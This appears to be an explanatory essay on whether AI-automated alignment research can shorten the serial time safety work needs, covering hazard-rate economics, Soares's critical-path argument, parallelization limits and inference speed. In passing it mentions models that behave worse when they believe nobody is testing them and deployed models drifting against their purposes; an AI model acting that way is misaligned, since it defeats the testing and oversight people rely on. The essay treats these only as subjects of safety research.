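# AI-automated alignment research and the serial time that safety progress needs

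## Hazard rates, safety knowledge and automated alignment research

Automated alignment research is research by AI systems, under varying degrees of human direction, on making AI systems pursue the goals intended for them. Much of the interest in it comes from its possible speed. Some of the work needed to make advanced AI safe may consist of steps that each depend on the result of the previous one, and adding people would not speed up such work. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has argued that parts of alignment research are like this. Fast AI researchers might be able to do years of this sequential research in months. If so, developers could use compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that run AI systems) to reduce the calendar time that safety research needs.

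One alignment task is to find out whether a model that behaves well in every test would behave worse if it could tell that nobody was testing it. An AI system can work on this by writing new test situations, running the model through them, reading the transcripts and designing the next round around whatever looked odd. *Capability research* makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. A typical task would be to change a training procedure until a model reaches the same score on a programming test with half the compute.

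Capability research and alignment research both consist largely of writing code and running experiments, so an AI system that is good at one is likely to be useful at the other. They also need the same chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of AI regulation. In the model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers, so any compute it uses for safety is unavailable for the other two. Safety research here includes testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as well as alignment.

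### Counting danger over time

The value of faster safety research depends on how danger builds up. Economists who study catastrophes typically measure this danger with the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI; other economists mean human extinction or an equally complete loss.

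Hazard rates add up. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year gives a *cumulative hazard* of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. With H for the cumulative hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens within the period is

1 − e^(−H),

which for H = 0.12 comes to about 11 percent. The answer is a little under 12 percent because the hazard of the later months matters only if the earlier months passed safely. Month by month, the chance of getting through the year is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886. Cutting the year into ever shorter slices brings that product to e^(−0.12), about 0.887.

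When the cumulative hazard H is small, it nearly equals the probability. The two diverge as H grows, because H has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed one. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. Halving that hazard to 0.69 lowers the probability to 50 percent, whereas halving the probability would lower it to 37.5 percent. A claim that a policy "halves the risk" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether "risk" means the cumulative hazard or the probability.

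Even a low hazard rate, if it stays constant, brings the probability of catastrophe close to one over a long enough period. At 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard H reaches 1.2 after ten years, which gives a 70 percent probability of catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that long-run survival requires the cumulative hazard over all future time to be finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

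### State hazard and step hazard

Danger from AI can come from having a system or from building the next one. *State hazard* accumulates with each month a model of a given capability is in use, while *step hazard* accumulates with each unit of capability gained, however fast developers gain it. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* illustrates state hazard with asteroids, since the chance that one will have struck the Earth keeps rising until somebody learns to deflect them. It gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of step hazard.

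Gan counts both kinds of risk for AI, which seems the safer choice. Training a stronger model is a step, because it creates something whose properties nobody yet knows. A model already in use may also start to act against the purposes it was built for, and each further month of use adds to the chance that it will.

Step hazards and state hazards respond differently to speed. Suppose that moving from one generation of models to the next carries a step hazard of 0.06, and that the existing generation carries a state hazard of 0.005 a month until the next one arrives. A company that makes the move in six months faces a cumulative hazard of 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. If the move takes twelve months, the total is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. The slower move is more dangerous because the step hazard is unchanged and the exposure to the old models has doubled. Delay helps only if something happens during the extra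 months that lowers the hazard itself.

For state hazard on its own, this reasoning favors speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with dangerous technology in general, not AI in particular, where the hazard rate today is 0.1 percent a year and the probability of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points because it removes ten years of exposure. The gain is small, but most people would expect faster technological progress to reduce the chance of survival.

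Step hazard is harder to pin down because its independence from speed is an assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard rate as depending on the pace of technological progress raised to some power. If the power is one, doubling the pace doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total hazard stays the same. Moving faster increases the total if the power is above one and reduces it if the power is below one. These results don't account for any safety measures people take in response. A power above one is plausible for AI, since a hurried developer has less time to examine a model before training its successor, but no measurement settles the question.

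### Safety as a flow and safety as a stock

Economists have modeled protection against catastrophe in two ways. Some models treat safety as a flow of spending that lowers risk only while it lasts, like wages for a night watchman. Others treat it as a stock of knowledge that keeps protecting after the work that produced it has ended, like a better lock design. Most of the well-known papers are closer to the flow approach, though their equations don't fit either category cleanly.

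Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP would be worth spending to make extinction by AI less likely. He assumes a single risk at the end of a period of about ten years, which is 1 percent if nothing is spent to reduce it. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each additional year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for the decade, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This eliminates two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent.

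Jones models spending as a flow, with no protection carrying forward past the end of the period. Within the decade, only the total matters, so a dollar spent in year nine protects as well as a dollar spent in year one. Jones therefore finds that a danger twenty years off calls for less spending per year, 10.2 percent of GDP, because more years can make up for less money in each. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school about Jones's estimate, describes the money as going to safety research. Research protects nobody until it is finished, and Jones's equation doesn't account for that delay.

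In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, society gives up part of its possible consumption in each period, through bans on risky production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate at any moment is

constant × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people still enjoy. In the simulation β is 2, so that giving up half of consumption cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. It stays there only as long as the sacrifice does. If people return to full consumption, the hazard rate returns at once to whatever the level of technology implies.

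Safety here is a flow, but how much of it people can afford depends on technology, which is a stock. Because β is assumed to be larger than α, a society can hold its consumption steady, put all further growth into safety and see the hazard rate fall. In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) name two indirect ways technological development can lower risk. One is that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, which is again a flow. The other is "technological solutions", which look much more like a stock.

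*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), an earlier paper by one of the two, models research more directly. Scientists in this model can work on safety ideas, and the ideas last. But an idea does not lower the hazard rate by itself. Workers have to use it to produce what Aschenbrenner calls safety goods, from pollution control to laboratory protection, and the hazard rate depends on the quantity of those goods and on total consumption. More ideas let each worker produce more protection, but if all the safety workers stopped working, the protection would stop too, whatever the scientists had learned. In Gan's model, by contrast, accumulated knowledge directly scales down every later hazard.

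Alignment work probably includes both stocks and flows. Having people or other AI systems monitor a deployed model is a flow, because the protection lasts only as long as the monitoring. A training method that reliably gives a model the intended goals would be a stock, if it carries over to later and stronger models. The case for faster research applies mainly to stocks.

### Why speed matters most for a stock

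A flow can lower risk on the day the spending starts, so how far it lowers risk depends mostly on the budget. A stock has to be built first, and until then the old hazard applies. The table compares spending that halves the hazard rate while it lasts with research that accumulates steadily and has halved the hazard rate by the time it ends. It gives the cumulative hazard in each of two years, again with a starting hazard rate of 0.01 a month and with the capability of AI systems held fixed.

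| Safety effort | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Spending that halves the hazard rate, ended after one year | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Research that takes twelve months to halve the hazard rate, then ends | 0.087 | 0.060 |
| The same research at ten times the speed, then ends | 0.063 | 0.060 |

In the first year, the spending gives more protection than the slow research, which protects little in its early months. By the second year, the spending no longer has any effect. Research at ten times the speed reaches its result in about five weeks, so it provides nearly all of the spending's benefit in the first year and continues to provide it afterwards.

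The effect is larger if the research continues. If it keeps halving the hazard rate every twelve months indefinitely, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.17, a probability of about 16 percent. At ten times the speed, the hazard rate halves about every five weeks, the cumulative hazard is 0.017, and the probability is under 2 percent. In this simple case, the cumulative hazard is proportional to the time each halving takes. Real safety research is unlikely to halve the hazard rate so regularly, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of it removes, as Gan notes. But faster research would lower the cumulative hazard even without regular halvings, because as long as protection has to accumulate, the speed at which it accumulates limits how soon risk can fall.

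AI systems will keep getting more capable in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example that they mean as a warning about their own argument for speed. They suppose that the hazard rate is the product of a technology level, which grows, and a second factor, which shrinks on a fixed schedule as protective policies and tools improve over time. If technology grows slowly enough, the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. If somebody speeds up technology past a certain point and the protective schedule doesn't change, the cumulative hazard becomes infinite and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. People who worry about sequential safety research have this situation in mind, where more compute speeds up capability while safety still improves only with the passage of time. Automated alignment research is a proposal to speed up the protective schedule too.

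The usual way to speed up research is to add scientists. In Aschenbrenner's equations, the rate at which safety ideas appear depends on the number of scientists raised to a power of at most one. If the power were one half, doubling the rate would take four times as many scientists. The equations set no minimum time, so with enough scientists, any stock of ideas could appear in a week. But a research project whose steps must be done in sequence does have a minimum time, which can be shortened only by doing the steps faster, not by adding staff.

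## Research steps that must follow one another

Two quantities limit how far extra staff can shorten a research project. The *total work*, W, is the time that one researcher would need to do all of it alone. The *critical path*, D, is the time that the longest chain of dependent steps takes, where each step needs the result of the one before. With n researchers who all work at the same pace, the project takes at least

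max(W/n, D),

meaning whichever of the two is larger. Hiring helps as long as W/n is larger. Once W/n has fallen to D, the longest chain sets the finishing date and further hires cannot bring it forward. Real projects usually take longer than this minimum, since people wait for one another and managers divide the work imperfectly.

### Soares's example

Soares applied this idea to alignment in *A note about differential technological development*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. He supposes that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of that work, 900 person-years split into 180 five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't make any of these go faster. W is therefore 1,000 person-years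 and D is 25 years.

| Researchers | W/n (years) | Shortest possible duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25 |

Forty people are enough to finish in the minimum time of 25 years. Four of them take the long pieces and the other 36 do five short pieces each. In a team of 1,000, four people still spend 25 years on the long pieces, while 180 finish the short ones within five years and 816 never have anything to do.

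Soares argues against a common defense of research that makes AI more capable, which is that it helps alignment even more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the long pieces will be finished a year before it arrives. Some researchers then find a way to get all 900 person-years of parallel work done, but their method also brings AGI two years closer. AGI now arrives in year 24, before anyone has finished the long pieces. The researchers have completed 90 percent of the work, but alignment fails when it would otherwise have succeeded. Soares believes that many alignment researchers are making this kind of trade.

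The example depends on when AGI would arrive. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the project would fail regardless. When the date is uncertain, the harm from a two-year acceleration is the probability that AGI would otherwise have arrived between year 25 and year 27, which could be a few percent or much more. For this reason, one commenter asked Soares for numbers. The commenter suspected that other effects of the research, such as its influence on the attitudes of people who build AI, often matter more than its effect on dates. Another asked whether capability research also has long chains of steps that must be done in order. If it does, people who advance only the parallel parts of both fields may not bring AGI much closer.

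### Whether alignment has long chains

The argument holds only if alignment research contains long chains of steps that must be done in order. Soares expects these mostly in theoretical work that depends on having the right concepts for thinking about minds. He thinks studying how existing models behave is much easier to do in parallel, because many people can make observations at once. As historical evidence, he cites Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which seem to him to have required a researcher to withdraw for years and rework the basic ideas. He also thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which only a new generation trained in the flawed version can replace. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that any number of people could fit them into five years.

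Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, had made a similar case earlier in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He argued that "Friendly AI", his name for what people now call aligned AI, would most likely fail because of the "serial research depth" it required. He thought developers could build unsafe AI by cobbling together many separate pieces, whereas safe AI would take more mathematics and more insight. Slower economic growth might therefore be good, because it would leave more years for safety work.

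Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this conclusion depends on five separate claims, including that serial depth is the main difficulty. He gave each claim at most an even chance of being true, and all five together less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into a long list of requirements, and that the same method would have ruled out the moon landing. He put the odds that safe AI involves insight-heavy problems of this kind at between two and four to one. The two disagree much less about serial depth itself than the 1 percent figure suggests, because that figure also covers claims about economic growth and how AI will develop.

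Some readers objected to Soares's choice of examples. One pointed out that they all come from mathematics or theory, which may be the most serial of human activities, and that engineering parallelizes far better, as the rapid technological progress of wartime shows. A defender of Soares replied that engineers need a well-specified problem, and that nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve even in principle, but that a huge number of engineers could work in parallel once someone has found the framework. This seems a fair answer, but it narrows Soares's claim. Only the search for a framework would then require a long chain of successive steps, and most of the later work could go quickly.

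A different objection is that alignment may not need a complete theory. One commenter suggested that a "craft" of alignment, meaning methods that work without anyone fully understanding why, might be good enough for AI systems up to some level of capability. Those systems could then help researchers extend the craft before developers built the next generation. This would replace one very long chain of research steps with a series of shorter ones, each with its own deadline. The commenter added that keeping the craft ahead of AI capabilities would probably require developers to agree not to build AI more powerful than they know how to align.

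### Whether researchers stack

Soares also assumes that ten people who each spend a year on a problem cannot replace one person who has thought about it for ten years, if the insight depends on a single mind having worked through everything that came before. An imaginary opponent in his post expects the best scientists and a great deal of money to move into alignment once AGI is visibly close, which would fit many researcher-years into the few calendar years left. Soares replies that even if this happened, it would help only if alignment needed little serial work.

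In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, however, Katja Grace argues that growth should make research less parallel and so favor projects that parallelize badly. When the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life. A researcher who loses less time to traffic and chores can take a problem further before a newcomer has to start again from ignorance, so one person can do in sequence what several would have shared. Her argument depends on growth giving people more time to think, and she acknowledges that it might speed up everything else and leave thinking as slow as before.

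AI researchers might work in parallel more effectively than people do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies of an AI system can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects this to allow a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies also share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

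Another of Soares's commenters raised a practical difficulty with giving priority to serial work. Researchers have to know which steps lie on the critical path, and that knowledge may come from parallel work. Fifty small projects might show that a promising theory is a dead end before someone spends a decade on it.

### Whether lost years come back

The third assumption is that researchers cannot later make up calendar time they lose now. Soares expects a handful of years at most between the first rudimentary AGI and the point when it is too late, so a 25-year chain of research steps would have to run almost entirely before that first AGI.

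Commenters who expected AI to improve more gradually thought the later period would be longer and more useful. One estimated that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Another replied that this interval is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand it.

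Soares's assumption holds if a step takes as long in 2040 as it does today. But the 25 years in his example are years of human work, and part of the delay he describes comes from waiting for a new generation of scientists to grow up. If AI systems could do each step ten times as fast, the same chain would take two and a half years, and starting late would matter much less.

### Scarce talent, duplicated effort and waiting

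Progress in alignment may be slow because the field lacks people, so slowness alone does not show that the steps depend on each other. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities. In the formula, this shortage is a small n, which recruitment fixes. Some skills may be harder to recruit than others. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote that humanity has plenty of technical talent it could move into safety research but much less untapped philosophical talent.

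Wei Dai also showed that calendar time can matter even if no step depends on another. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, with people now doing 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. In a stagnant economy, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5 percent a year, unsafe AI arrives after about 35 years. Safety researchers have done about 100 of their 2,000 units by then in either case, but growth has removed 65 years in which something else might have happened, such as a shift of effort from one project to the other. Adding safety researchers would solve the problem in this example, but not if the obstacle were a long chain of dependent steps.

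Duplicated effort can look like serial dependence too. Two teams that make the same discovery have produced one discovery, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the rate of progress. Economists represent this with an exponent on research labor, like the one in Aschenbrenner's equations, and call it λ (lambda). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a growth model of automated AI research, uses an equation that amounts to

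rate of progress = c × A^(1−β) × L^λ,

where A is the level of technology, L is research labor, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how much progress AI researchers could produce in a decade, sets λ at 3/4. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the rate of progress by 68 percent.

Such an exponent still sets no minimum time. In Soares's example, forty researchers need 25 years. If duplication were the only obstacle, with λ at 3/4 and ideas getting no harder to find, about 2,900 researchers could do the same work in one year, but no number could if the work had a critical path of 25 years. Trammell considers the usual assumption implausible for this reason. He describes engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many of them there are, they will not do it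 in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the standard models, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once that they now have to test one at a time. Better tools can therefore shorten a project's critical path. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions in a note, crediting Trammell, that a growing population of AI researchers might take the most parallel tasks first, so that each further addition helps less. An exponent that describes ordinary growth in research effort would then poorly predict the effect of a sudden thousandfold increase. Research effort grew by only about 4 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, and Trammell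 thinks that a shortage of researchers and equipment usually limited past progress more than parallelization technology did.

Finally, alignment researchers may be unable to answer some questions until better AI systems exist to study. One of Soares's commenters gave an example from interpretability. People cannot make much sense of the features that a small network learns from images of handwritten digits, but they can make sense of most of those that a larger network learns from photographs. Faster capability research shortens this wait, but leaves less time for a chain of theoretical steps that researchers could begin now. The two cases therefore call for opposite policies, although from outside both look like a field that needs more time. They can also occur together. If a 25-year chain cannot begin until a suitable model appears in year ten, it ends in year 35.

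### Time-compression diseconomies

Economists who study business strategy have noticed that money is a poor substitute for time. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) argue that companies struggle to copy a successful rival partly because they cannot buy certain assets, such as a reputation or research know-how, and have to build them up over years. They compare a company's stock of know-how to water in a bathtub, which research spending fills slowly and obsolescence drains.

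Dierickx and Cool call the extra cost of hurrying *time-compression diseconomies*. In their research example, a steady rate of spending over a given period adds more know-how than twice that rate over half the period. Students on a one-year MBA may likewise learn less than students on a two-year course, even if the school doubles everything except the time. Dierickx and Cool cite 1960s studies of industrial research in support, and say that crash programs are typically less effective than slower ones. They also caution that many assets do not behave like this.

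Duplication alone can produce this effect. With λ at 3/4, twice the researchers working for half the time produce about 84 percent as much. The loss is worse when a critical path limits progress. If Soares's project hired 80 people for twelve and a half years, it would use the full 1,000 person-years, but each of the four long pieces would be only half finished.

*Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) simulates how productivity, cycle time and limits on how much an organization can absorb contribute to the cost of hurrying. Cycle time is the closest of these to serial dependence. If every experiment takes six months and each one depends on the last, a laboratory can complete only two rounds a year, however large its budget.

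### A proof and a search

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that a certain training method gives a model the intended goals. The proof needs ten lemmas (intermediate results), each of which takes a month and relies on the one before. The total work is ten person-months, and the critical path also seems to be ten months.

The research may take much less than ten months. If the mathematician can write down all ten statements at the start, ten colleagues can each take one, assume that the earlier lemmas are true, and finish in a month. They can work in parallel even though the proof is still sequential, but they risk wasting the work on the last seven lemmas if the third turns out to be false. The research takes the full ten months only if nobody can tell what each lemma should be before seeing how the previous one came out. Soares's case for long chains is strongest when, as here, people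 do not yet know what they should be trying to prove.

A broad search over training methods, by contrast, can run mostly in parallel. Suppose a laboratory has 200 candidate methods, and one researcher needs two weeks to train a model with one of them and test its behavior. The total work is 400 researcher-weeks, but the critical path is two weeks, because with 200 researchers and enough chips the laboratory can test all the methods at once.

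That search works only if the list already contains a good method. If the laboratory tests 40 methods, studies the results and uses them to choose the next 40, five rounds require the same 400 researcher-weeks of work but take at least ten calendar weeks. Even with more compute, the laboratory could not avoid these rounds by trying every possibility. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Each training run also contains computations that must wait for earlier ones.

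Most alignment projects probably fall between these two cases. In interpretability, for example, many people can examine different parts of a model at once, but one commenter on Soares's post observed that working out how to interpret such models at all may have to happen in sequence.

### How long the path is

Nobody has measured alignment's critical path. Soares made up the 25-year figure for his example, and says even that feels fast to him for the kind of conceptual progress he has in mind. In his historical cases, some important theories took individuals years of concentrated work, but he chose those cases because they fit his argument, and they don't establish how many such theories alignment needs.

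There is also little written debate. In 2020 a LessWrong user posted *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, asking for an article that explained the idea. Respondents suggested Yudkowsky's 2013 post and a podcast interview in which Christiano appears to reject the idea.

Measurement is difficult partly because a critical path is easiest to see once a project is over. A construction company can work one out in advance because it knows the steps, but alignment researchers do not agree on what theirs are. For AI research in general, Trammell says the parameter describing how fast the limits on parallel work recede has "barely been studied". He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experiment would show the group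 size beyond which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. We would learn less from it about alignment theory, where there is no score to improve and the hard part may be deciding what the task is.

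## Which parts of research compute can speed up

Developers can use compute to run more copies of an AI researcher or to make each copy work faster. Running more copies reduces W/n, the total work divided among the workers. Making each copy faster reduces W/n and also shortens the critical path D. Only faster work directly shortens a chain like the 25-year one in Soares's example.

Compute can more easily increase the number of AI researchers than the speed at which each one works. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading AI company could use its existing compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. By comparison, such companies employ thousands of human researchers.

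### Guessing ahead

Extra copies can shorten a chain indirectly by starting later steps on a guess, like the colleagues who each took one of the ten lemmas. Suppose that each step takes a month, that researchers can guess its result correctly 80 percent of the time, and that they start five successive steps at once. The first step is always useful, the second is useful with probability 0.8, the third with probability 0.64, and so on. On average, a month's work then advances the chain by

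1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.4 steps.

Starting more steps adds less and less, and the average can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the guesses are right only half the time, the limit is 2.

A laboratory with plenty of compute could prepare for every possible result instead of guessing which one will occur. If each step has three possible results, covering five steps in a month takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 projects, and covering ten steps takes 29,524. The number of projects grows exponentially with the number of steps covered. Somebody must also list the possible results in advance, which is hardest in the kind of research that Soares worries about.

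### How many copies

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. They estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends mean companies could run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

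The tenfold figure comes mainly from prices. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words). Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04.

They then project how AI research effort grows in the decade after it equals that of all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years takes roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment.

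In all these figures, better software and more chips go toward running a larger population of AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that companies could instead run smarter models or give each AI researcher more time to reason. Extra reasoning time lets an AI follow a longer chain of thought but not think faster, so it shortens the critical path only if the deeper thinking saves a later step.

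In their note about AI researchers taking the most parallel tasks first, they calculate how little a huge population of researchers might speed up progress. They assume that progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, about thirteen times as fast. That would be just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, but the calculation leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear once this is included.

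### How fast one model can work

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. Spreading the model over more chips divides this work, but the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in each of the model's layers, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, approximates the time per token as

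layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + model size / (N × memory speed),

where N is the number of chips and 4 is the number of times per layer that they exchange results. The table applies this to Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of parameters, on Nvidia's H100 chips, which read 3.3 terabytes a second.

| Chips | Reading memory (milliseconds per token) | Exchanging data (milliseconds per token) | Tokens per second |
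|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

The best number of chips is 26. Beyond that, extra chips make the model slower, whatever the laboratory is willing to pay.

Faster generation also costs more per token. Providers keep prices down by having the same chips answer many requests in a batch, so the chips read the parameters only once for all of them. But each extra request adds data that the chips have to exchange, so providers must use smaller batches to answer faster. Erdil's full model includes this effect. The next table compares the speed that customers who value speed highly would choose with the highest speed possible at any price, assuming that an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

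| Model | Chosen speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens | Maximum speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 61 | $4.53 | 106 |

Each model's maximum speed is at most twice its chosen speed, so a laboratory with an unlimited budget could run millions of copies of one of these models but only about double the speed of each copy.

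These are calculated speeds for models and chips in use in 2024, so the prices are out of date. The rates of improvement are more informative. Erdil finds that each new generation of Nvidia chips allowed about 25 percent more tokens per second at the same cost per token. Specialized chips from the company Groq read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100 but produced tokens only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based services. Serial speed has improved slowly compared with the tenfold yearly fall in cost that MacAskill and Moorhouse report.

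Better software helps more. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This is the same method as starting research steps on a guess, and Erdil calculates that it can halve the time per token. The speeds in the second table already include it. Shrinking a model also speeds it up, by roughly the square root of the reduction in size. If developers could fit the same ability into a tenth of the parameters, the model would be about three times as fast and cost less to run.

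Research may be slow work for a model because it involves long records of earlier attempts. With 100,000 tokens of earlier text, Mistral Large 2, another model Erdil examines, has to read 36 gigabytes of stored data about that text for each new token. At the same rental price, this reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens, and sharing the chips among more users does not reduce that cost.

These speeds are hard to compare with human thought. A hundred tokens a second is about 75 English words a second, roughly thirty times the pace of speech. An AI researcher can also work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which adds another factor of about four. But a model may write several pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees immediately, while on other problems the expert may be slower and need a week. A fifty-fold speed-up for thinking and coding seems possible, but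 these figures don't establish it.

Much larger speedups would need a different technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AIs doing research could focus on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. An AI would have to think 4,000 times as fast as a person to fit even a thousand forty-year careers into a decade.

### Training runs, experiments and people

Thinking is only part of a research cycle, and when an AI system does it, most of the remaining time is spent waiting for results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that AI agents took between 4.1 hours (the fastest agent) and 13 hours (the slowest) on average to produce a whole research paper. Experiments took 67 to 83 percent of that time, and revision only 3 to 8 percent.

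However, the papers' average score fell slightly when the researchers reran one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, on more powerful chips with a matched budget. Experiments took most of the time in this study, but the agents' own judgment and skill probably limited the quality of the work.

Part of the delay in a real laboratory is waiting for chips to become free. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. More chips would shorten the wait, but more AI researchers would lengthen it, since each of them needs chips both to run on and for its experiments.

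Even with enough chips, an experiment takes time because each update in a training run starts from the result of the last. Chan and colleagues say the largest training runs can take three months or more, and consider them the most important slow step in AI research. An alignment project that needed a new model of that size at every stage could complete at most four stages a year.

Developers can avoid some long training runs by continuing to improve one model after its main training instead of starting again, or shorten them with more efficient methods that reach a given level of ability with less training. Researchers can also test an idea on small models and extrapolate, although the result may not hold at full size. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these alternatives can replace long training runs, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would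 hold back progress.

How quickly developers can find a failure by watching AI systems in use depends on the failure. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, a developer with enough compute can simulate millions of conversations in parallel and find the problem within a day. If it misbehaves only after working with the same people for six months, the developer has to wait six months or build a realistic simulation of that period. The simulation might run faster, but only if other models convincingly played the people, since real people would still react at human speed.

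People also have to choose directions, approve expensive runs and check results. Some of the delay in these steps comes from rules rather than thinking time. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice. An AI adviser could have prepared the papers in minutes without changing the date.

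### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If experiments are slow or scarce, AI researchers might make up for it by thinking harder about which ones to run. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if σ is below one, and the scarce input eventually limits total output.

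*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and human labor, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Wages at these companies rose while compute became much cheaper. In the baseline version, the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and would make compute and labor good substitutes.

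The other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the most advanced models. Because those models grew so quickly, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

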